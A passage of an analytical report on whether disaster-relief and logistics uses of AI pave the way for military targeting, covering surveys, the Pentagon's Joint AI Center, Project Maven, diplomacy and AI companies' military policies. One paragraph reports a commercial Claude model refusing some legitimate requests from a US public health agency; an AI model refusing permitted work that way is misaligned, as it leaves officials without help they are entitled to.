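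Guo and colleagues partly remedied this by combining an existing model with two small networks, one that sees only the building and another that trains on buildings with swapped surroundings. Each network takes less than an hour to train on a single processor. With these networks, the models found 13–39% of the damaged buildings in a synthetic test, up from 1–6%. On real isolated damage the gain was much smaller, and three of the nine models got slightly worse. Relief workers have good reason to want isolated damage detected more reliably, because a gas explosion or a partial building collapse leaves the same pattern as a missile. More reliable detection would also make the software more useful for judging strikes.

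### Familiarity with AI and support for weapons

Harmless uses of AI may produce useful software without changing people's minds. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, automated cyber defence and autonomous weapons. People rated their support from 1 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour).

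Weapons were the least popular use in both years, and average support for them fell from 2.20 to 2.03. In 2020 the other three uses all scored about 2.4. Horowitz and colleagues also compared people by familiarity with AI. Their 2020 index gave points for using AI at home, at work and to choose music or films, and for answering two questions about AI correctly. People who scored higher were more supportive of every use except weapons.

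The results for the individual parts of the index are more mixed than the overall result, which seems reassuring for anyone who fears normalisation. The table shows how much support changed with each step on a measure, after adjusting for age, sex, education, party and several other characteristics. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Vehicles | Surgery | Cyber defence | Weapons |
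|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole familiarity index (0 to 5) | 0.09† | 0.10† | 0.06† | −0.01 |
| Use of AI at home or work (0 to 2) | 0.16† | 0.20† | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Use of AI to choose music or films (0 or 1) | 0.20† | 0.20† | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Correct answers about AI (0 to 2) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.14† |
| Use of ride-sharing apps (1 to 5) | 0.19† | 0.09† | 0.09 | 0.15† |

For weapons, the flat overall result combines two opposite associations. People who knew more about AI were less supportive, while people who used it at home or work were somewhat more supportive, though the result for use falls just short of statistical significance. If harmless applications lead people to use AI without teaching them much about it, the average for the whole index could be falsely reassuring.

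The ride-sharing result is a reason to interpret all of these links cautiously. Horowitz and colleagues expected people who already let someone else drive them to be more open to self-driving cars, and they were. But frequent users of apps such as Uber were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, by nearly as much. Ride-sharing is very unlikely to accustom people to such weapons, so its users probably differ from other people in ways the survey did not fully capture, such as income or a general liking for new technology. The same may be true of people who use AI at work.

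Support also seems to depend on circumstances. In the 2020 survey, average support was 2.31 for using autonomous weapons in a mission of high importance to US national security, compared with 2.03 for developing them in general. The questions were worded differently, so this comparison is not a controlled test. The result is consistent with the history of Windracers and Wingcopter, where war explained more than familiarity did.

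The study is a limited test of the normalisation claim because it compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they became more familiar with AI. It measured familiarity with consumer technology, not disaster relief. The cyber defence question did not mention the armed forces, so its result is weak evidence of whether people come to accept AI in military supply or intelligence. Few respondents knew AI well, with 65% scoring 0 or 1 on the index and only three people scoring 5. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, which gave far more people direct experience of AI.

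### What AI professionals will work on

The views of people who could write targeting software matter more directly than the public's, because they can refuse to write it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in images, and the company did not renew its contract. In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested how much the purpose of a military project affects such objections.

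Researchers emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies in spring 2020, and 160 replied. Each respondent who reached the experiment read about one randomly chosen, imaginary Defense Department contract that their employer might bid for. The humanitarian versions involved predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief. The battlefield versions involved augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective. Another version applied AI to office work.

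Among people who read about relief within the United States, 86% were willing to work on the project, compared with 81% of those who read about relief abroad with allies. Only 42% were willing to work on headsets for American combat operations. People offered a humanitarian project most often said they would express interest in joining, while those offered a battlefield project most often said they would avoid it. Few people in any group said they would resign or protest in public.

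Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the familiarity survey. The project's purpose changed people's willingness even though the same department was paying in every case. But only 21 people read about American relief and 19 about American combat. By a rough calculation, the true gap between those two groups could be anywhere from 17 to 70 percentage points. The 4% who answered the email may also have had unusual views. And the project involved a headset, so the experiment did not measure willingness to work on target selection or weapons.

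The experiment shows that a humanitarian purpose makes it easier to recruit engineers, but not whether they would stay if the purpose changed, because nobody in it took part in a relief project and then received a battlefield offer. Other answers suggest that some would be uncomfortable, since the most common objection to taking the department's money was discomfort with how it might use their work. Among people with a negative view of department-funded work, 45% said that an administrative or non-combat purpose would make them more willing to do it, compared with 25% of those with a positive view. A relief project could therefore bring in the people most likely to object later.

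People who had worked for an employer with Defense Department contracts were more positive about military AI, especially if they had worked on the contracts themselves. This could be due to normalisation, or to people who disliked military work avoiding those employers, and the survey can't separate the two. Two-thirds of those asked had never heard of the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted that February. More than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness, and nearly all the others said they were more willing.

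A separate survey by RAND, an American research organisation, asked software professionals about a wider range of military uses. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two surveys and reports that comfort in the RAND survey varied with factors such as lethal force, human oversight and the scale of destruction. Respondents were uniformly uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised, though most were willing to work on some military projects. Engineers who become comfortable with software for supplies may therefore remain uncomfortable with software for strikes.

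### Small requests before large ones

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published an experiment on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request comes before a larger one. They asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of people who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had first agreed to display a small road-safety sign. Even a first request about a different cause, such as keeping California beautiful, raised agreement to nearly half.

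Later research suggests a smaller but real effect. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 results from studies with 31,242 participants, in which people did, recalled or imagined something good and then faced another moral choice. In foot-in-the-door studies with requests to help others, the effect was 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.59. For a yes-or-no request, that is roughly equivalent to agreement rising from 30% to 49%.

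The same analysis found evidence for moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people more willing to do something bad afterwards. The effect was 0.25 standard deviations in studies that measured bad behaviour. If it is real, an engineer who has spent a year on flood maps might feel entitled to worry less about the next contract. But moral licensing has replicated poorly. In one well-known experiment, people who had rejected openly prejudiced statements were then more likely to express discriminatory views. The original effect was 0.87 standard deviations, but a large replication across many laboratories found 0.15. Ferguson and colleagues also cite a reanalysis suggesting that the average effect in earlier reviews might be close to zero once corrected for publication bias.

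In door-in-the-face, which reverses the order of foot-in-the-door, someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that a 2021 repeat of the original 1975 experiment succeeded, with similar compliance. This result does not support foot-in-the-door, but it complicates the idea that a harmless start is the natural way to win people over. A ministry could also propose armed drones, lose the argument, and then get surveillance drones as a compromise.

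The foot-in-the-door effect is the closest laboratory parallel to the normalisation claim, but the two differ in important ways. The reliable effect in Ferguson and colleagues' analysis comes from studies in which both requests were for something good. Someone who sees defending Ukraine as another way of helping people might similarly move from medical deliveries to military supply. But these studies don't show that agreeing to the first makes people more likely to agree to the second if they see it as taking part in killing. The experiments also put both requests to the same person, usually within a short time, whereas different people may make the two decisions in a company or ministry.

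A closer test would randomly assign engineers or officials to a relief project or an ordinary commercial one, wait several months, and then offer them military work ranging from supply to weapons. If those from the relief project accepted more of this work than the others, that would be evidence for normalisation. If they accepted supply work but refused target selection, the relief project would have normalised only some military work.

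## Defence AI programmes and partnerships that began with disaster relief

From 2018 until 2022, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the US Defense Department's main office for putting AI into use. Its first project was disaster relief, and within about a year its director announced a much larger combat project. This looks like a clear example of a benign start leading to military use. The centre's history is also easier to check than most companies' histories, because its leaders had to explain their plans to Congress.

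### Wildfires and helicopters

The Pentagon created its Joint AI Center in June 2018. That autumn its chief architect, Brendan McCord, told a technology conference that the centre's first initiative was about natural disasters, starting with floods and wildfires. FedScoop's *Leadership offers a few clues on how the Pentagon’s new Joint AI* reports that a team had already worked with relief agencies during Hurricane Florence on a prototype for finding people and checking infrastructure. The centre had about 40 staff, on loan from other parts of the department, and McCord called the effort "a very humble first start".

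By February 2019 the centre was running two pilot projects. One mapped the edges of wildfires from drone video. The other predicted faults in the H-60 helicopter, chosen because the special forces already had good data from theirs. In Federal News Network's *DoD rips wrapping paper off of new Joint AI Center* (2019), the new director, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, calls relief work an "open AI mission" that outsiders were eager to join, whereas they "might have some concerns" about other projects. Shanahan knew about such concerns from leading Project Maven, the programme for analysing drone video that Google left after its employees protested.

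Firefighters needed better maps because they usually got new ones only once or twice a day, and each was often at least eight hours old when it arrived, according to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *The JAIC Is Supporting National Guard Efforts to Combat Destructive Wildfires* (2019). Shanahan said the project came from a pressing need of the state and federal governments and was not the centre's own idea.

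CrowdAI, a small American company, built the wildfire software, FireNet. CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire Mapping* (2022) describes how it works. An MQ-9 drone of the California Air National Guard films the fire and sends the video to an operations centre. Software links each frame to a latitude and longitude, and a neural network marks the burning areas. Software then joins the frames into a map, which the Guard shares with firefighters.

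The United States has used the MQ-9, or Reaper, for many of its drone strikes. FireNet's neural network could only recognise fire, but the other steps would be much the same for mapping enemy vehicles. If the military reused anything from the wildfire project in combat, it was more likely to be those steps than the trained model.

### The combat project

On 30 August 2019 Shanahan told reporters that the centre's "biggest project" in the fiscal year starting that October would be "AI for Maneuver and Fires" (fires are attacks with artillery, missiles or bombs). Inside Defense described the project as the centre's first publicly acknowledged work on direct warfighting. According to MeriTalk's *JAIC Chief Predicts Breakout Year for AI Capabilities*, the planned products included tools for developing targets, swarms of autonomous systems and ways to shorten the time between detecting a target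 and shooting at it. These products belong to the third and fourth degrees of military use, target selection and weapons.

The centre had obtained tens of thousands of records of soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan calling for fire support, and wanted to use them to speed up the handling of such requests, so the project did not depend on data from disasters. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Moving to Battlefield as Ethics Weighed* reports that special forces and others were clamouring to try AI. The centre expected about 40 people at a workshop on the subject, and more than 130 came.

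Planning had begun months before the announcement. In February 2019, weeks after taking over, Shanahan said the centre was exploring a project for 2020 to speed up command and control against "peer and near-peer" competitors, a phrase that usually means China and Russia. In March he told a Senate subcommittee that the project was at an early stage (Shanahan, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*).

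The centre's budget request from the same month was less specific. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) says the centre's purpose is to preserve and expand America's military advantage, and that its AI is meant to "enhance readiness and lethality". But the only new project it describes in detail is for cyber defence. Shanahan later told reporters that he had budgeted for a combat project without giving much detail, because he had soon realised it would be "insane not to" have one.

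| Date | Relief and maintenance | Combat |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | None | Project Maven sends its first algorithms to special forces |
| Autumn 2018 | Disaster response is the centre's first initiative | No combat project announced |
| February–March 2019 | Pilots for wildfire maps and helicopter repairs | Shanahan describes early work on a project aimed at rival powers |
| August–September 2019 | Wildfire system is about to have its first field tests | "AI for Maneuver and Fires" becomes the main project for 2020 |
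| Autumn 2020 | Relief is no longer named among the centre's six areas | Joint warfighting is the "flagship" |

### Whether relief opened the way

The dates make it unlikely that success in relief persuaded the Pentagon to try AI in combat. When Shanahan announced the combat project, the wildfire system had not yet had its field tests with the California National Guard. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s AI Center is Developing Tech that Could Revolutionize Disaster Response* (2019), published the same month, reports that the centre still planned to fly sensors over the fires. By then the relief project had produced publicity and a hurricane prototype, but hardly any results that could have persuaded a sceptic.

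The opposite reading, that combat was always the aim and relief was an easy start, fits better. The most direct support comes from Nand Mulchandani, the centre's technology chief, in an interview for *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Keeps Branching Out* (Tadjdeh, 2020). He called relief and maintenance "starter AI projects" and said that their algorithms "were not that hard", while joint warfighting was the department's hardest problem. By then the centre had a reason to present its history as a planned progression, but Shanahan had made a similar point beforehand, when he told the Senate that the centre needed early successes to show what AI could do.

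The centre's general purpose was military from the beginning, but "always the aim" goes slightly too far. Shanahan's account suggests that nobody had worked out a combat project when he arrived in January 2019. The people who proposed the wildfire work to the centre wanted better wildfire maps, whatever its leaders hoped to learn from making them.

Relief work may have helped the centre in less visible ways. Shanahan told the Senate that the early projects would increase the centre's credibility and expertise, and that relief work would produce tools and partnerships useful to many other missions. That resembles the political momentum Volokh described, but the timing of the funding does not fit well. The centre had less than $90 million in 2019 and asked for about $268 million for 2020 before either pilot had reported results.

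Recruitment is more plausible. In the experiment by Aiken, Kagan and Page, AI professionals were about twice as willing to work on disaster relief for the department as on combat headsets. Shanahan's remark about an "open AI mission" shows that he expected such a difference. But there is no record of how many people or companies joined for the relief work and stayed for the combat project.

Mulchandani also described a plan to get people used to AI. The centre would begin with tools that support human decisions, train commanders to "absorb" them, and then "work our way toward things like autonomy". The plan is better evidence of deliberate normalisation than anything in the wildfire project, but it began with combat decisions and was aimed at commanders, so it would have been possible without any relief work.

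### Budgets and the handover of relief

The budget books show how the plans changed but don't break the money down by project. The first two rows of the table come from the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Budget Estimates* (2020). The last row and the later figure for 2021 come from the following year's book (Defense Information Systems Agency, 2021).

| Fiscal year | Research budget | Plan for relief | Plan for combat |
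|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $183.8 million, after Congress cut $25 million | Test disaster maps with the units that will take them over | Begin the joint warfighting initiative |
| 2021 | $137.1 million | Begin handing the work to other parts of the department | Build tools for identifying, tracking and targeting |
| 2022 | $10.0 million, after $106.4 million moved to a different account | Continue damage assessment and search and rescue | Begin handing over tools for target development and precision targeting |

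In February 2020 the centre planned to hand over its relief and maintenance projects and use the freed resources for new ones. The book attributes a planned cut of $51.8 million mostly to transfers of relief, maintenance and cyber tools. Relief's share can't be worked out from this figure, because spending on other projects could have risen at the same time.

In May 2020 the centre chose the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton as its main contractor for joint warfighting, in a deal worth up to $806 million over several years. That maximum was more than four times the centre's research budget for 2020.

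The relief work lasted longer than the plan suggested. The centre gave it a name that suggests a security programme, "Threat Reduction and Protection", but the tasks listed for 2022 were still damage assessment, search and rescue, and finding blocked roads. According to CrowdAI's slides, Congress took disaster response away from the centre in 2020. The budget books describe a handover followed by more development, so the company may have meant only part of the work.

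The California Air National Guard and the state's firefighters used FireNet through the 2021 fire season, and Raj (2023), in slides for a government advisory committee, described it as still in use. Three months later the Swedish arms maker Saab bought CrowdAI, the company that built FireNet. Whether this counts as a move toward military use depends, as with the delivery drones, on whether one looks at the service or the company.

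The National Guard has other fire-mapping tools. In its FireGuard programme, intelligence analysts use an algorithm from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to spot new fires in satellite and drone images, according to the National Guard. The U.S. Army's *National Guard employs AI to battle wildfires, improve disaster response* describes a later project, Theia, which matches live video to maps and marks roads and landmarks. In both projects, military staff and methods moved into relief work.

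The helicopter project was military from the start and became more so without changing its function. The centre passed its engine model to an Army aviation school and to the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, whose crews fly commandos on raids. Predicting engine trouble is support, the first degree of military use, and it seems benign mainly because nobody objects to safer helicopters.

### Project Maven before the wildfires

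Project Maven began in April 2017, more than a year before the centre, to help analysts find objects in drone video. It sent its first algorithms to special forces in Africa and the Middle East that December. Maven remained a separate programme from the centre, under the Pentagon's intelligence chief, although Shanahan led both.

The wildfire tools drew on Maven, so the first transfer went from the battlefield to disaster relief. Shanahan told the Senate in March 2019 that the centre was already applying Maven's lessons and reusable tools to wildfires and hurricanes. Roll Call's *Pentagon using artificial intelligence to track wildfires, study chaos of combat* (2020) gives the same account and describes the tools as coming from the fight against the Islamic State.

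The wildfire work may in turn have helped military AI. Shanahan told Roll Call that wildfires have "applicability to what you encounter in combat", because in both cases the software must take in a lot of live data and deliver results quickly to several organisations. A limit on what the fire maps could be used for would not have covered the skills and procedures involved. However, Shanahan regarded labelled data as the scarcest resource, and images of wildfires could not replace the about 40 million objects that people with security clearances had labelled in military video for Maven.

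### The Maven Smart System

Maven later gave its name to a larger product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines information from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

Those exercises began in 2020 with targeting. John Cogbill, a general in the corps, told a conference that Scarlet Dragon was "initially just a fires exercise", according to MeriTalk (2024). Software searched images of a wide area for possible targets, and soldiers sent them digitally to whoever would fire on them. The corps then used the system during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when commanders needed a single picture of people, aircraft and threats around the airport. In February 2024 American officials disclosed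 that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

After Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States in September 2024, the corps used the system to map closed roads, phone outages and requests for supplies. C4ISRNET's *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief* (2024) reports that this was the first time the corps had used the "battlefield capability" for disaster relief. Officials used the maps to decide where to send medical supplies and how many truckloads of water an area needed. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response* (2024) adds that the maps helped find places aid had not yet reached.

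The hurricane response was the first time anyone had run Maven on an unclassified network, according to War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College. This let civilian agencies share the same map. It could make later work with civilians or foreign partners easier, but it was not a step towards targeting, which Maven already did.

Military use grew quickly afterwards. In December 2025 the corps tested drones in an exercise that shared targeting data through Maven, according to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. By March 2026 every American regional command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it long-term funding. His stated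 reason was that the system would help American forces "detect, deter, and dominate" their adversaries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), which is based on a letter that Reuters saw.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that by the time of that war commanders were using Maven to pick out priority targets, find the unit best placed to attack each one and choose the weapons. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so battle damage assessment had become part of the same program. The White House said that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. It has not published how many of those targets Maven proposed.

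A programme of record with users in every command is close to normal under the norms test, because a commander who refused to use it would probably have to explain why. Officers got used to it through exercises and air strikes. The hurricane work came about four years after the first targeting exercise, and Feinberg's 2026 argument was about combat.

### DART and the Gulf War

Like Maven, an earlier American military AI, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), proved itself in a task other than shooting. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it, and American forces preparing for war with Iraq used it in 1991 to plan the movement of troops and equipment. Such a plan lists what has to travel, where it starts, when it must arrive, and which ships or aircraft can carry it. One late ship can disrupt hundreds of other entries. DART let planners change an entry and check by simulation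 whether the rest of the plan still worked.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that DART's plans covered up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and that it produced in hours what had previously taken weeks. DARPA said that this one program had more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. Whether it did depends on how much a faster deployment is worth, but the claim was a powerful argument for an agency defending its research budget.

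DART is a precedent for starting with logistics, but not for starting with something harmless, because its first important job was to help move an army to a war. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, launched in 1983, had already paid for work on AI for combat, including an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Those projects were harder and delivered less. AI for logistics came into service first because logistics was the easier problem, and Mulchandani gave the same reason almost thirty years later for the centre's choice of relief and maintenance.

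### Singapore and the AI Partnership for Defense

The centre also started with relief when it looked for partners abroad. On 27 June 2019 it announced that it would work with Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency on AI for disaster response, so that rescuers could search faster and decide sooner where to send help. C4ISRNET reported that the partnership then covered only relief, but that the two sides had discussed other work. According to *DoD, Singaporean Gov’t Launch AI Implementation Effort for Disaster Response* (Rivers, 2019), they planned to extend it to other uses, including defence operations. Relief was therefore an openly announced first step, and the partners had not promised to limit their work to it.

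In September 2020 the centre brought together a wider group, the AI Partnership for Defense. Its 13 founding members included the United States, Britain, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea. They discussed how to put ethical principles into practice, prepare data and train staff, and issued a joint statement in favour of responsible use of AI. Singapore, Germany and the Netherlands joined in 2021.

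The AI project with Singapore is better explained as a product of existing trust than as its source, even though what followed looks like the spillover that Haas described. Singapore had been an American military partner for decades. It has let American forces use its bases since 1990, and the two governments had already listed disaster relief as an area of cooperation in a 2015 defence agreement. Of the 13 founders, only the United States had been part of the Singapore agreement, and nearly all the others were American allies or close partners.

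Close partners may also value disaster relief for military reasons. JCIE's *Strategic Assistance*, a project by a Japanese and an American research centre, examined how the United States and Japan could make disaster relief a key part of their combined security strategy in Asia. Joint relief missions let two armed forces practise sharing information and supplies. This can build their confidence in each other and help them fight together, but it can also make a third country more suspicious.

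### What disaster diplomacy has achieved

The larger hope is that relief can improve relations between governments that don't already trust each other. In *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012), Ilan Kelman, a researcher at University College London, examines both failures and famous successes to explain how disaster work influences conflict and why it often doesn't. Kelman concludes that disasters do not create new diplomacy but can speed up a process that has already begun, usually for weeks or months. Over longer periods, other political factors matter more.

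Greece and Turkey are the standard example of disaster relief improving relations between countries. Each sent rescuers to the other after earthquakes in August and September 1999, and relations improved markedly. But their foreign ministers had begun talking earlier that year, so the earthquakes added public support to an existing policy. In December 2003 an earthquake destroyed much of the Iranian city of Bam. The United States flew in aid and temporarily relaxed some sanctions, but Iran declined a proposed visit by a senior American delegation, and the dispute over its nuclear programme continued.

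The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is the most useful comparison because it hit two places with civil wars on the same day. In Aceh, Indonesia's government and separatist rebels made peace within eight months. In Sri Lanka, the government and the Tamil Tigers quarrelled over who would distribute the aid, and full-scale war returned in 2006. The two sides in Aceh had begun secret contacts before the tsunami, and their agreement required the rebels to hand over weapons and the government to withdraw troops, with foreign monitors watching. Each side gave up some military strength, which is the kind of restraint Kydd's theory treats as evidence, and the relief work did not replace it.

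Kelman's cases mostly concern aid after single disasters, so they don't rule out that years of routine cooperation could do more. The armed forces of the United States and China held a yearly exchange on disaster management for more than a decade, up to 2020, and it grew from visits and briefings into practical exercises. Even so, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The two countries restored regular high-level military communication only after a presidential summit in November 2023.

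### Talks about military use itself

Some governments negotiated over military AI directly instead of starting with harmless topics. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call for responsible use.

At the same meeting the United States put forward its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version, from November 2023, calls for ten measures. These include having senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, testing systems throughout their working lives, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but not China or Russia. It isn't legally binding, and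 it bans no type of system. The February draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left out that provision.

The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, included that commitment in a document that 61 countries supported, but China did not. Two months later, however, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending supported its 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

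The two countries returned to the subject later in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account of the meeting, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

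| Route | Year | What the parties put in writing about military AI | United States and China both taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore relief agreement | 2019 | No limits | No |
| AI Partnership for Defense | 2020 | General support for responsible use | No |
| REAIM, The Hague | 2023 | General call for responsible use | Yes |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | Ten measures, not binding | No |
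| REAIM, Seoul | 2024 | Principles, including human control over nuclear weapons | No |
| Biden–Xi meeting | 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| REAIM, Spain | 2026 | Twenty principles | No |
| Trump–Xi meetings | 2026 | Talks and an incident channel, with no written rule on military decisions | Yes |

The direct talks produced nearly all of the written commitments on military use. Comparing them with the relief agreement with Singapore is a little unfair, because that agreement was meant to produce better rescue software. Working together on relief may still have made countries readier to accept limits later. Singapore did endorse the Political Declaration, but so did dozens of countries that had no relief agreement on AI with the United States. Good relations with Washington better explain who endorsed it.

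The direct route also has a weakness, because the most detailed texts are supported mainly by countries that were unlikely to fight each other, and the promises that include both the United States and China are short and cover little. The United States endorsed the Political Declaration more than two years before it used Maven to choose targets in Iran. The declaration does not forbid this, provided that officials oversee and test the system.

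None of these texts lets one country inspect another's software, so each government has to judge the others by what they do. The incident channel, a confidence-building measure, could provide some evidence. An older example of such a measure is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their warships and aircraft when they met at sea, and arranged to discuss violations every year. They did not need to start with a harmless subject, because both navies wanted to avoid collisions. AI accidents could create a similar shared interest. If China or the United States used the channel to report a failure of its own, the other would learn more than it would from another joint statement, because the admission could embarrass the government that made it.

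## AI companies: from limited uses to general military contracts

Windracers had to design and fit new equipment before its cargo drone could carry out the missions Ukraine asked for. A large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, can go from office paperwork to intelligence work without modification. The same model can summarize a maintenance report for a clerk and a file of intercepted messages for an analyst, so only a rule, a contract term or a refusal can prevent the second use.

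### Where the limits are

In the earlier example, a ministry that had already paid for a relief platform still had to pay 15 for the targeting add-on. With a language model, the add-on costs almost nothing if the task is reading or writing. Other military work takes more preparation. Software that proposes targets needs live data and maps, which Palantir's Maven system combines with whichever model it uses. The model's maker also needs clearance to handle classified information. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

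According to the order, Anthropic restricts Claude by training it to behave in certain ways, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and having customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the safeguards only record a risk score for each request, and Anthropic can't see the scores. It also can't read the Pentagon's requests, or change or switch off a model the Pentagon is already running. The court therefore called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

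Training a model to refuse requests is harder to get around than a contract, but it can block legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. A model that can't always recognise a public health official would also be unreliable at distinguishing a relief planner from an army supply officer.

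Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, argue that the versatility of such systems gives them a particular potential for harm, because nobody can predict all their uses. That is a good reason to doubt that a company can separate civilian and military models, but it doesn't show that using a model for translation makes anyone more likely to use it for targeting. Changes of purpose are also hard to track, because an office can go from the first degree of military use to the second in an afternoon without the supplier knowing, and there may be no purchase order for outsiders to find.

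### Google's withdrawal and return

Google's best-known early military AI project was already intelligence work. In September 2017, the company took a contract under Project Maven to help identify objects in drone video. Fortune (2018) reported that Google described the purpose as "non-offensive", but that more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the deal.

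Google said the contract was worth only about $9 million and mostly involved open-source software. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that internal emails valued it at $15 million, potentially rising to $250 million, and that executives saw the project as a way into much larger cloud contracts. Google therefore hoped a small, restrained project would lead to bigger ones, but it did not need to persuade the Pentagon to use AI.

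On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract. Work would continue until March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts. A week later, Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that "saving lives was the overarching intent" of the Maven work. That may have been Google's intent, but the Pentagon decided how to use the results, and Greene acknowledged that Google could not control every later use of its technology.

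Google published its AI principles the same day. It ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Google kept these harmless uses after staff had objected to a more contentious one.

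The promise lasted more than six and a half years, but it did not stop Google from joining Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022 on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025, Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Manyika and Hassabis (2025), in *Responsible AI*, explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and was growing as common as mobile phones. They also pointed to global competition and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law, but don't name any forbidden use. Google (2026) says these principles still guide its work.

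The comparison with mobile phones is close to the normalisation claim because it uses AI's familiarity as a reason to drop a special rule. But people had become familiar with AI through search engines and office software, not disaster relief. The old promise led Google to give up a contract it expected to grow, but the Pentagon expanded Maven with other suppliers.

### OpenAI's first military uses

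OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, comes closest to having started with a benign application. Until January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. That month it deleted the military ban but kept a rule against using its models to harm people or develop weapons. It gave two examples of government work that few people would oppose: it was working with DARPA on tools to protect open-source software from hackers, and it had begun talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans.

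The new policy allowed much more than these examples, because a ban on weapons doesn't cover supply, planning or intelligence. OpenAI had opened the first two degrees of military use with a single edit. In December 2024, eleven months after citing veterans' welfare, it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American maker of drones and other weapons, to help American forces detect, assess and respond to attacking drones. OpenAI said this would protect troops. Destroying a drone need not hurt anyone, but software that helps soldiers decide which aircraft to shoot down belongs to the third degree, target selection.

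In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote about health care for service members, procurement data and cyber defence, which might have led readers to think the contract was mostly for administration. The Pentagon wrote in its own notice that the work would cover "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

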